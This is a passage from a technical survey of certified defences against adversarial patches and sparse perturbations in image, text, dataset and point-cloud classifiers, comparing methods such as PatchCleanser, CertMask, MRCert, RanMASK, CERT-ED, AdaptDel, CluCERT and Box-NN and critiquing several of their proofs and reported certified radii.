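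In *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to estimate the patch's size from the attacked image. They allow for patches of up to a quarter of the image, so they start with masks larger than that and shrink them until no mask gives consistent labels. They then pass the estimated size to an existing defence. The estimate depends on the assumption that any visible pixel of the patch can mislead the classifier. An attacker could design a patch in which only the centre is harmful, and the search might then settle on masks that are too small. The size estimate has no guarantee against such an attacker, so the combined system has no guarantee either.

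Column smoothing cannot certify an image against a patch that runs its full width. PatchCleanser handles an unknown shape better because it can combine masks of several shapes. Six rectangles, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, cover every rectangular patch with up to 1% of the pixels. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Xiang and colleagues certified 49.8% against all these shapes at once, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

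Hiding two separate patches requires two masks, and certification requires checking every combination of four masks. Certified accuracy on the same photographs was 45.8% for two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square.

### Training for masked images

Column smoothing needs a base classifier trained on narrow views. PatchCleanser's guarantee holds for any classifier, but the share of images it can certify may depend heavily on training. Xiang and colleagues normally fine-tune their networks with Cutout, which hides two random squares in each training image. They also tested the same networks without it:

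| Data and network | Certified accuracy without Cutout | Certified accuracy with Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViT | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN), ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |

An ImageNet transformer performs almost as well without the extra training, but a network that reads house numbers does not, presumably because a mask can cover most of a digit.

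Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found the same problem with German traffic signs. Their normally trained ResNet-50 labelled 96.1% of the clean signs correctly under PatchCleanser, but only 4.8% had a certificate against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. When they examined the failures in a smaller network, a mask near the edge produced an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks produced one of 50% to 59%. Signs for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

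Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's own masks, choosing central masks more often. Certified accuracy for ResNet-50 rose to 60.0%, and clean accuracy fell to 93.7%. Under a real attack, PatchCleanser with the normally trained ResNet-50 did slightly worse than no defence, at 74.6% against 76.6%. With the new training it reached 85.7%. They trained each network only once, and they tested digital patches but not printed stickers.

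In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) also avoid retraining by using masks with existing semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel. On ADE20K, a set of annotated scenes, their method guarantees correct recovery of 46% of pixel labels on average against a patch covering 0.5% of the image.

### One round is enough to raise an alarm

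Detecting a patch is easier than recovering the correct label. Minority Reports, a defence older than PatchCleanser, applies one round of masks and raises an alarm if the labels disagree. If the model correctly labels every one-mask copy of the clean image, it also correctly labels the copy of the attacked image in which the mask hides the patch. The labels therefore either all agree on the right answer or disagree and trigger the alarm. An attacker can force an alarm every time, which may be acceptable if a person can take over but is a serious problem for a driverless car.

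In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Minority Reports certified 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, 12 percentage points more than PatchCleanser, although the two figures measure different guarantees.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) aim to recover the label from a single round of masking. They arrange the masks so that k of them hide each possible patch, with k = 6 in their main experiments. If all the labels agree, CertMask returns that label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

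On ImageNet with a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues report 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy. The certified accuracy is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. They present this as their largest gain, but their results include bigger ones, up to 18.5 points with a ResNet and a 3% patch.

CertMask's cost grows in proportion to the number of masks, but that number can be large. For a 32 × 32 patch and their 48 × 48 masks, the formula in the paper gives

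⌈3 · 224/16⌉ × ⌈2 · 224/16⌉ = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks,

where 16 is the difference between the widths of the mask and the patch, and 3 × 2 gives the sixfold coverage. This is more than the 666 copies PatchCleanser needs in its worst case. CertMask is cheaper only if both methods use masks of the same size. With 48 × 48 masks, PatchCleanser would need 144 masks and up to 10,440 copies. Challenger masking had in any case already provided a linear method for labelling, with a proof.

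The rule for choosing the label has a more serious problem. Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a photograph of a dog. Six masks hide the patch and give "dog". The other 1,170 copies show at least part of the patch, and the usual worst-case assumption is that the attacker controls all their labels:

| What the attacker does with the other 1,170 copies | Dog | Cat | Fox | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
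| Makes them all "cat" | 6 | 1,170 | 0 | Dog |
| Leaves one as "dog" and makes the rest "cat" | 7 | 1,169 | 0 | Cat |
| Makes six "fox" and the rest "cat" | 6 | 1,164 | 6 | Unclear, since two labels appear six times |
| Leaves one as "dog", makes six "fox" and the rest "cat" | 7 | 1,163 | 6 | Fox |

The rule works only if the attacker fools every copy that shows any of the patch and no second wrong label appears on exactly six copies. A patch that fools fewer copies can therefore defeat it. Some masks leave only a thin strip of the patch visible, and the classifier will probably still label those copies "dog". That raises the count for "dog" above six, so the most common label wins.

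Counting the same labels differently could not fix this. Suppose the patch on the dog is in the top left corner, and the attacker makes the six masks over a patch position in the bottom right give "cat" and the remaining masks give "fox". A photograph of a cat with a patch in that bottom right position could produce the same labels from the same masks. Any rule based only on those labels gives both photographs the same answer, so it is wrong for at least one of them. PatchCleanser's second round can distinguish them because it includes a copy that hides both positions. That copy contains no patch, so its label is "dog" for one photograph and "cat" for the other.

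The proof in *CertMask* does not cover split votes. The paper's four theorems establish when a mask hides a patch, how many masks k-fold coverage requires, and how close one of the layouts comes to that minimum, but they do not show that the rule returns the right label.

The reported accuracies look more like those of a detection guarantee. For a 3% patch, a single layer of masks gives 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified accuracy, and repeating the same masks six times gives the same figures. A check that all the one-mask copies agree would produce this result, since repeating a mask only repeats its label. If that is the check, the 75.5% should be compared with the 74.3% for Minority Reports, and the gain is about one point instead of 13.4.

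### Certifying an image that already carries a patch

PatchCleanser can recover the right label from an attacked image, but it cannot certify that it has done so. Nobody knows the true label in use, so the certification check has to compare the classifier's labels for the two-mask copies with its label for the whole image. Suppose a patch has changed the whole-image label from "dog" to "cat". If the clean image had a certificate, the classifier still outputs "dog" when a mask hides the patch, so the labels disagree and the check fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that the check fails for every such image.

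A vote avoids the problem because the winning class needs only a large enough lead, not every vote. Applying more masks in PatchCleanser would not help, because the classifier would still give different predictions for different masked copies of the attacked image.

MRCert, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, uses different tests for images that look clean and images that look attacked. It labels an image in four steps:

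1. If every copy with two masks has the same label as the whole image, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
3. If there is none, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added, and return that label.
4. If there is none, return the label of the whole image.

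An image that passes step 1 is certified if all its three-mask copies also get the same label as the whole image. An image labelled in step 2 is certified if some mask's label stays the same when any three more masks are added.

The certificate must hold for every image that differs from the input by one patch, because the clean original is one of them. If the input is already attacked, some of those images contain two patches, the existing one and a new one, which is why a fourth mask is needed.

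Let A be the mask that passed the four-mask test, and let y be its label. For a new patch anywhere on the input, let B be a mask that hides it. The label under A and B is then y, and stays y when any two more masks are added. When MRCert labels the image with the new patch, any label it returns in step 1 must match the label under A and B, which is y. In step 2, a mask with a wrong label fails when A and B are added to it, and a pair with a wrong label fails in step 3 for the same reason. The pair A and B passes step 3, so MRCert never reaches step 4. It therefore always returns y, including for the clean original. This guarantee requires the input to be clean or altered by a single patch of the assumed size.

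Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on patched versions of 500 images from each dataset. With patches 16 pixels wide, the undefended classifier labelled only 14.6% of the ImageNet images correctly. MRCert returned and certified the right label for 35.1% of the images that classifier got wrong. PatchCURE certified none of them, as the proof implies. PatchCURE recovered the right label for 67.6% of all the patched images, compared with 62.4% for MRCert, but without any indication of which labels could be trusted. With patches 32 pixels wide, MRCert's 35.1% fell to 24.8%.

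Those figures come from one attack. A stronger result is available for clean images. If all the four-mask copies of a clean image agree, then every patched version of it will receive both the right label and a certificate. The last column gives the share of ImageNet images for which this holds, with a voting method called CrossCert for comparison:

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, clean image | Certified even after any one patch |
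|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | CrossCert's vote | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | CrossCert's vote | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert keeps the high clean accuracy of masking, but its stricter tests lower ordinary certified accuracy by 6 to 14 points. With 32-pixel patches, that accuracy is slightly below the vote's. On CIFAR-10 with patches of this size, the vote is also marginally ahead in the last column, at 28.6% against 28.2%. A user who can rule out tampering before certification would do better with PatchCURE.

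MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues describe this as close to the 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser and 41 for CrossCert. That is surprisingly fast for a test with up to four masks, since 36 masks can form 66,711 combinations of one to four. MRCert is built on PatchCURE's code, and reusing the early layers probably saves much of the computation. Extending the method to N patches would require agreement across combinations of 2N masks.

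## Words, sequences and point clouds

A text is a row of positions, each holding one word, so randomized ablation applies to it directly. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) hide random words, classify many such copies and take a vote. Their method, RanMASK, has an advantage over ablation for images because language models such as BERT and RoBERTa are trained to predict words hidden behind a mask symbol. That symbol can serve as NULL, and the network can already handle missing words. Zeng and colleagues still train the network further on masked copies.

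### Five words out of fifty

Suppose a film review has 50 words and each copy shows 5 of them. The overlap formula and majority condition used for pixels then give these thresholds:

| Replaced words ρ | Overlap probability Δ | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.192 | 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.276 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 0.853 |
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.923 |
| 6 | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| 7 | 0.546 | impossible |

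If 90% of the copies vote "positive", the majority condition certifies four substitutions. The new words can be anything, including synonyms and misspellings such as "w0rthwhile". Earlier certified defences such as SAFER cover only synonyms from a table the defender knows in advance. Zeng and colleagues object that attackers can use larger tables or generate synonyms with a language model.

The certificate covers replacement by any possible word, including replacements that can change the correct label of a review, such as "dreadful" for "wonderful". When the correct label does change, the certificate guarantees that the classifier keeps the old one.

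### RanMASK's factor β

Zeng and colleagues also try to tighten the bound. Some copies that show an attacked word did not vote for the winner before the attack, so the winner cannot lose their votes. If β is the winner's share of the vote among the clean copies that show at least one attacked position, the winner keeps at least p − βΔ of all votes, instead of p − Δ.

This is correct for a known set of positions. The product βΔ is the quantity uᵢ in the proof of Levine and Feizi's theorem, and it depends only on the clean text and the positions, whatever words the attacker writes. Metzen and Yatsura use the same idea when they count separately for each patch position. But the attacker chooses the positions, so a valid certificate needs the largest β over all sets of ρ positions.

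RanMASK uses the average β instead of the largest. One of its algorithms draws random sets of positions and averages their β, but the certification algorithm replaces β with the clean vote share p, because Zeng and colleagues found the two almost identical in their experiments. They would agree for any classifier, since the average of β over all sets of ρ positions always equals p. Every copy shows the same number of words and therefore overlaps the same fraction of the possible sets, so the average gives every copy equal weight. The largest β cannot be smaller than the average, so p is the lowest value it could have, whereas the certificate needs an upper bound.

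This can fail, for example, on a 20-word review with one visible word per copy, where 16 of the 20 copies vote "positive". For seven substitutions Δ is 0.35, and RanMASK's formula gives 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.52, which is above 0.5, so it certifies seven. But an attacker can replace seven of the 16 words behind the positive votes with words like "awful", which leaves nine positive votes out of 20 and changes the label. The majority condition certifies only five substitutions.

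Real texts have the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues note that the sentiment of a text depends largely on a few words. Copies that show one of those words probably vote correctly almost every time, so β is close to 1 for the positions an attacker would choose. In the 50-word example, replacing β with p adds one word to the radius at vote shares of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.98.

The clean text contains enough information to compute a valid factor. For every set of ρ positions, one would count the winner's votes among the copies that show any of them, and use the largest count. With 50 words and five changes, there are 2.1 million sets. The same sampled copies can be used for all of them, but the confidence bound must hold for every set at once. With 5,000 copies, a simple bound allows for an error of about four percentage points. At a vote share of 0.9, the gain from β is at most about that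 much, so it would disappear unless the sample were larger.

### The published radii

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. AG News contains short news items on four topics, with about 43 words each, and SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews. Each certificate used 5,000 copies at 95% confidence. The last column gives the largest radius that the majority condition allows for a text of 43 words in AG News or 19 in SST-2, even with a unanimous vote:

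| Data | Words masked | Clean accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| AG News | 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| AG News | 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| AG News | 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |

Several of these medians are impossible, and β does not explain them. With 40% of the words masked, each word is visible in about 60% of the copies, so even RanMASK's own formula guarantees the winner no more than about 40% of the votes after one substitution. The cause seems to be the published certification procedure, which raises ρ by one until the test fails and then returns the value that failed, making every radius one too large. A rerun in *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) supports this explanation. With 80% of the words masked, the median on AG News was 2 instead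 of 3.

Both errors affect the main result, a certified radius of five words on AG News. For a 43-word text with four visible words, a reported radius of 5 corresponds to a vote share between about 0.75 and 0.84. The majority condition certifies only three substitutions over nearly all of that range.

Zeng and colleagues compare their certified radius of five words, or 11.6% of an average text, with Levine and Feizi's eight pixels, or 1.0% of an MNIST image, and attribute the difference to β. Most of the difference comes from the length of the inputs. With 10% of the words visible, the largest possible radius is six substitutions whether the text has 50 words or 500, which is 12% of the shorter text but only 1.2% of the longer one.

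RanMASK did well against real attacks. Under TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, RoBERTa's accuracy on AG News was 15.8% without a defence and 55.1% with RanMASK at 90% masking. Zeng and colleagues warn that voting can make such results misleading. With BERT and 5% of the words masked, accuracy under TextFooler was 68.6% when the system counted votes but 13.2% when it added up the copies' scores. Changing one word often doesn't change the vote count, so the attack gets no information about which word to change next. At 90% masking, the gap was much smaller (51.9% against 47.3%).

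*RobustMask* (2025) adapts random masking to search engines, where an attacker rewrites a document to move it up the rankings. The certificate must show that the document ranked K-th still scores higher than an attacked document originally ranked below it.

### Filling in the gaps

A text with 90% of its words missing is hard even for a language model to interpret. SelfDenoise, by Ji and colleagues (2024), therefore uses a large language model to fill in the masked words before classification. *MaskPure* (2024) also masks words at random and fills in the gaps.

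Using a model to fill in the hidden words does not weaken the certificate if the model uses only the visible words, because it then counts as part of the base classifier. This holds even if the model samples words at random, since a masked copy that hides every attacked word has the same distribution of completions for the original and attacked texts.

However, *MaskPure*'s radii have the same problems as RanMASK's. It also replaces β with the clean vote share, and it reports a median radius of 1 on AG News with only 10% of the words masked. No majority vote can certify a radius of 1 at that masking rate.

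If a language model is used to choose which words to hide, the proof must account for it. In some attack tests on SST-2, Zeng and colleagues were more likely to mask words to which a language model assigned low probability, since an attacker might have put them there. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.9% to 23.4%. But a changed word can then affect which other words stay visible, so the formula for Δ no longer applies.

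### CluCERT

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, combine synonyms with two kinds of filtering. They object that masking destroys the grammar of a sentence, while refilling it with a language model is slow and may change its meaning. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and only a fixed number of the most important ones stay in the text.
2. The method makes 1,000 copies and replaces random words in each with synonyms.
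3. It turns each copy into a vector that represents its meaning, groups similar copies into clusters, and discards all but the largest cluster.
4. A language model labels the remaining copies, and the method certifies the largest radius for which the winner's lead exceeds 2γΔ, where γ is a factor of at most 1.

The method needs no access to the inside of the model, so Wang and colleagues could test it on ChatGPT-3.5. They report these average certified radii, including results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They gave the two earlier methods the same shortened texts:

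| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT also did best against real attacks. TextBugger, which alters words and characters, succeeded against RanMASK on 47.1% of AG News texts and 52.3% of SST-2 texts, compared with 29.8% and 41.3% against CluCERT. CluCERT processed the copies about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise. These results are useful in practice and do not depend on the certificate.

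The certified radii are much less convincing. An average of 1.16 on GSM8K means CluCERT certified many problems against any change to one word, including a number. Changing a number usually changes the right answer, so either these certificates are wrong or the model gives the same answer even when the right one has changed.

An appendix to the longer version, *CluCERT* (2025), defines the factor γ as the highest probability, over all allowed attacks, that a copy showing a changed word receives a different label. A bound on that probability would give a valid certificate, but the probability depends on the words the attacker writes, so it cannot be determined from votes on the clean text. The appendix also assumes that each choice of visible words produces one fixed copy. Taken literally, the definition then makes γ equal to 1 if any attack can change the label of a single copy.

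The appendix then sets γ to the clean vote share, assuming that a copy's label is approximately independent of whether the copy shows an attacked word. But an attacker will look for the words the label depends on most, and the assumption fails for those words.

The error can be larger than with RanMASK, because the margin condition must also limit how many votes a rival gains. For example, a 20-word text with one visible word per copy might produce a vote of ten to five to five. With γ = 0.5, the formula certifies four substitutions, but three are enough for a rival to win by eight votes to seven. The formula also applies the largest discount to the least certain predictions, since a lower vote share means a lower γ.

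**Synonyms.** The proof assumes that the replacement for a hidden word depends only on the visible words. But CluCERT looks up synonyms of the hidden word in WordNet, a database of related words, and in similar sources. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the copies that should hide this word contain synonyms of "polite". The attack can therefore influence every copy, so Δ no longer limits its effect. SelfDenoise avoids this problem by filling in masked text.

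**Choosing important words.** Wang and colleagues compute the radius on the shortened text, but the attacker changes the original. Suppose CluCERT keeps the second to fifth words of a six-word text, and the attacker replaces the first word with a more striking one. CluCERT then keeps the new word and drops the fifth, so the shortened text changes from words 2, 3, 4 and 5 to words 1, 2, 3 and 4. This one substitution changes the word in all four positions. A rule that judges each word separately and masks it in place, such as a fixed list of unimportant words, would be safe.

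The theorem about Δ applies to the vote over all copies, so it does not cover a vote taken after some copies are discarded. Suppose 60 of 100 copies vote "positive" and 40 "negative", and the largest cluster contains 50 of the positive copies and 5 of the negative ones. Keeping only that cluster raises the lead from 20 percentage points to 82. In the 50-word example, that would raise the radius from 0 to 4 even with γ = 1. But the attack can still change the copies in the cluster, and it may also make a different cluster the largest.

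Wang and colleagues prove that clustering increases the radius if it increases the winner's lead, but they do not prove that the radius formula remains valid when the lead is measured after clustering. The usual confidence bounds also require independent votes, but the choice of cluster depends on the whole sample. A base classifier that abstains on unclear copies would be a safer filter if it processes each copy separately and the abstentions still count towards the total. Levine and Feizi's column smoothing handles blank columns this way.

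### Insertions and deletions

All these certificates compare texts position by position. "I really like the movie" and "I really do like the movie" differ at every position from the third onwards, so inserting a single word can move a text outside the certified radius. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding a blank to the original text wherever the attacker inserts a word, but the certificate would then have to hold for the text with the blank, which the defender never tested. Zeng and colleagues accept that RanMASK cannot certify deletions.

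*RS-Del* solved this problem for malware by deleting parts of the input instead of masking them. *CERT-ED* applies the method to text and extends it from two labels to any number. It deletes each word independently with probability q and closes the gaps, so the remaining words' original positions are lost. The certificate covers edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

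Let L be the winner's lead over the runner-up, and suppose the attacker makes r edits of one kind:

- **Insertions.** With probability q^r, random deletion removes all the new words, which leaves a copy that could equally have come from the original. The attacker may control all the other copies. The winner is safe if q^r · L > 1 − q^r.
- **Deletions.** A share q^r of the original's copies already lack the words that the attacker removed, and these copies behave exactly like copies of the attacked text. The remaining copies can account for at most 1 − q^r of the lead, so the winner is safe if L > 1 − q^r.
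- **Substitutions.** The ordinary margin condition applies with Δ = 1 − q^r, so the winner needs L > 2(1 − q^r).

With q = 0.9 and a lead of 0.8, the certificate covers 15 deletions, 5 insertions or 4 substitutions. Deletions are the least dangerous because they add no misleading words. Huang and colleagues prove that the radius for substitutions also holds for any mixture of the three.

They compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five datasets, using RoBERTa for both. IMDB contains film reviews, SpamAssassin contains emails, and LUN and SatNews test whether a classifier can recognise unreliable news:

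| Data, average length | Words hidden or deleted | RanMASK, accuracy | RanMASK, median radius | CERT-ED, accuracy | CERT-ED, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 38 words | 80% | 93.9% | 2 | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB, 231 words | 90% | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin, 228 words | 90% | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN, 270 words | 90% | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews, 385 words | 95% | 90.1% | 7 | 92.1% | 8 |

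The radii are nearly the same, but CERT-ED's also cover insertions and deletions. This extra protection barely reduces accuracy, and on the four datasets with longer texts CERT-ED is slightly more accurate. Huang and colleagues suggest that hundreds of mask symbols may impair the network's predictions, while in a short text the masks help by preserving the length. Deletion also makes the copies shorter, so CERT-ED was about three times faster.

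### Deleting more from longer texts

With a fixed deletion rate of 90%, no text can have a radius above six substitutions, even if it has thousands of words. Longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with length:

q(n) = max(q_min, 1 − c/n),

where n is the number of words and c is the average number that remain in a long text. For SpamAssassin, with q_min = 0.9 and c = 23, an email of 1,000 words has a deletion rate of 97.7%. That raises its largest possible radius from 6 substitutions to 29.

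The proof is harder because inserting or deleting words changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate. The original and attacked texts can then produce the same copy with different probabilities. For copies that both texts can produce, the ratio of these probabilities depends only on how many words remain. The proof sorts the copies by that number and assumes that the winner's votes lie on the copies whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor. To certify a radius of r, the algorithm checks every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to r, which takes less than 5% of the running time.

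AdaptDel+ also groups texts by length and uses training data to choose how many words to keep in the texts of each group. The table gives clean accuracy and, in brackets, the mean certified radius. Yelp contains reviews rated from one to five stars.

| Data | No defence | RanMASK, 90% | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, at least 90% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 69.3% | 57.2% (0.61) | 58.6% (0.75) | 57.0% (0.99) | 56.2% (0.77) |
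| IMDB | 93.5% | 86.9% (2.33) | 88.3% (2.35) | 88.0% (2.86) | 88.1% (2.77) |
| SpamAssassin | 98.0% | 97.7% (5.09) | 97.8% (5.03) | 97.7% (6.25) | 96.9% (12.35) |
| LUN | 99.2% | 97.9% (4.83) | 98.2% (4.94) | 97.9% (5.65) | 95.1% (10.69) |

AdaptDel's mean radius is 17% to 62% larger than RanMASK's, with almost the same accuracy. The comparison understates the improvement, since RanMASK's radius covers only substitutions. AdaptDel+ more than doubles RanMASK's radius on SpamAssassin and LUN, but loses nearly three points of accuracy on LUN.

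Much of that larger gain probably comes from deleting more words overall. With a minimum deletion rate of 95%, plain AdaptDel reaches a mean radius of 11.58 and an accuracy of 97.7% on SpamAssassin, which is arguably better than AdaptDel+'s result. On IMDB, the same setting gives a radius of 4.26, well above AdaptDel+'s 2.77, but accuracy is about three points lower.

Heavier deletion also makes certification faster. A SpamAssassin email took 13.9 seconds to certify with RanMASK, 4.1 with AdaptDel and 1.9 with AdaptDel+. Against five real attacks, AdaptDel did about as well as CERT-ED, so its larger certificates brought no clear practical advantage in those tests.

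### Deleting examples from a dataset

The sequence can also be a dataset. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies random deletion to a dataset used to study the inside of a neural network. A circuit is a small part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. To find one, researchers run the network on examples of the concept and keep the neurons or connections that seem to matter. Replacing a few photographs can produce a quite different circuit, so the circuit may represent only those photographs rather than crocodiles in general.

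Anani and colleagues delete random examples from the dataset many times and look for the circuit each time. Every neuron or connection then has a vote share, the fraction of runs that include it. If this share is above a threshold τ, the component belongs to the certified circuit. If it is below 1 − τ, the component stays out, and otherwise the method abstains. The certified number of edits to the dataset is

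r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log q⌋.

This is CERT-ED's formula for two labels, since a share of τ means a lead of 2τ − 1. With τ = 0.9 and q = 0.9, the radius is 4.

According to the theorem, the decision about each certified component stays the same after r edits, but the formula seems to ensure something slightly weaker, that the share stays above one half. A component with a share of 0.91 could fall to 0.81 after one substitution, which is below τ, so the method would abstain. Still, no component could move from inside the circuit to outside it, or the reverse, within the radius.

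The method produced smaller and more accurate circuits in image networks and in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. On photographs unlike those used to find the circuits, accuracy improved by up to 56%, with up to 41% fewer neurons. In the language model, the circuits had up to 80% fewer connections and the same or better accuracy. The crocodile circuit kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds.

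A stable circuit can still represent the wrong concept. If nearly every crocodile photograph also showed water, a neuron for water could easily pass the test.

### Points in space

A 3D point cloud, such as one produced by a laser scanner, is a set of points on the surfaces of objects. An attacker can move points, add false ones or remove real ones. Huang and colleagues list PointGuard, by Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), among the methods related to theirs. PointGuard draws many random subsets of k points, labels each subset and takes a vote.

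Point clouds are simpler than texts in one respect. The points have no order, so adding one does not shift the others. For a cloud of n points, an argument like the one for random deletion gives a condition for each kind of attack on r points:

| Attack | Share of copies in common, s | Condition on the lead L | Largest r for n = 1,024, k = 16, L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points | C(n−r, k) / C(n, k) | L > 2(1 − s) | 31 |
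| Adding points | C(n, k) / C(n+r, k) | s(1 + L) > 1 | 38 |
| Removing points | C(n−r, k) / C(n, k) | L > 1 − s | 97 |

Moving a point is the most harmful change because it removes a real point and adds a false one. Each moved point counts as one change, so the certificate covers 31 points moved any distance but not a slight rotation of the whole object, which moves every point.

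## Sparse certificates that do not use ablation

Ablation hides most of the input and treats the base classifier as unknown, but two other approaches do neither. Box-NN is a simple classifier that uses every pixel and has its own certificate. Direct verification uses the weights of an ordinary trained network to prove that changing a few pixels cannot alter the predicted label.

### Counting the pixels outside a box

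Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) describe Box-NN (box nearest neighbours) in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. A box gives each pixel a range of allowed values. Every box has a label, and several boxes can share one. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, which is also the fewest pixels that must change to move the image into the box. Box-NN returns the label of the nearest box.

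Here are two invented boxes for the five-pixel image used earlier:

| Pixel | Value in the image | Range in the "3" box | Range in the "8" box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 |

The image is at distance 0 from the "3" box and 4 from the "8" box, so its label is 3. Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest box and d₂ the distance to the nearest box with a different label. Changing one pixel can raise d₁ by at most one and lower d₂ by at most one, so the label stays the same if fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels change.

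In the example, that covers one change. Setting the first pixel to 0.7 and the second to 0.2 puts the image at distance 2 from both boxes, so the label depends on how the classifier breaks ties. Pal and colleagues' formula for certified accuracy also counts a radius of exactly half the gap, which their theorem doesn't cover. If their code follows that formula, their published medians could be one pixel too high.

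Box-NN works like a vote with one voter per pixel, because each pixel can add at most 1 to any distance. On MNIST the largest possible radius is 391 pixels, compared with 11 for randomized ablation with 45 visible pixels. In practice the radius depends on how well the boxes fit the data.

Pal and colleagues start with boxes that extend 0.1 on either side of randomly chosen training images. They then adjust the ranges by gradient descent to widen the gap between d₂ and d₁. The number of pixels outside their ranges has no useful gradient, so during training they replace it with the total amount by which pixels fall outside.

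### Small volumes and separated classes

Box-NN grew out of two theorems about when a robust classifier can exist. They use the volume of a set of images, which is the chance that an image with uniformly random pixel values belongs to the set. A class is localized if nearly all of its images lie in a set of small volume.

For the first theorem, suppose that some classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of inputs when an attacker can change ε of the n pixels. Then for at least one class, a set S contains at least 1 − δ of the images and satisfies

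volume of S ≤ C · e^(−ε²/n), where C = 1/(1 − v),

and v is the volume of all the images to which the classifier gives that label. If the classes are equally common, every class has such a set, with δ multiplied by the number of classes.

The proof uses a result by Michel Talagrand. In a space with many dimensions, nearly every point is within a limited number of coordinate changes of any set that isn't tiny. Applied to the images that receive some other label, the result implies that only a small volume can lie more than ε changes away from them. The images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack must lie in that volume.

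The bound is weak at the radii that current methods reach. For MNIST with 13 changed pixels, the exponential factor is 0.81 and C is at least 1, so the bound allows S to fill most of the space. Real digits surely occupy far less than that, so the theorem adds little at this radius. With 100 changed pixels, the factor falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Localization alone cannot guarantee a robust classifier, because the sets for two classes might overlap, so the second theorem also requires the sets to be separated. Suppose each class k has a set Sₖ that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class's images, and at most a share γ of the class's images lie within 2ε pixel changes of another class's set. Then there is a classifier with an error rate of at most δ + γ under attacks on ε pixels.

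This classifier gives label k to every image that is within ε changes of Sₖ and not within ε changes of any other class's set. An image in Sₖ that is more than 2ε changes from every other set keeps its label after an attack on ε pixels, because the attacked image is still within ε changes of Sₖ and more than ε from the other sets.

Pal and colleagues point out that the bounds in earlier impossibility theorems depend on how densely a class's images are packed, and become vacuous when the class is sufficiently localized. The theorems therefore do not show that every classifier must be vulnerable in high dimensions, as they had seemed to. However, the second theorem gives no way to find the sets Sₖ. Boxes are a practical substitute because their distances are easy to compute.

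### Digits and clothing, but not photographs

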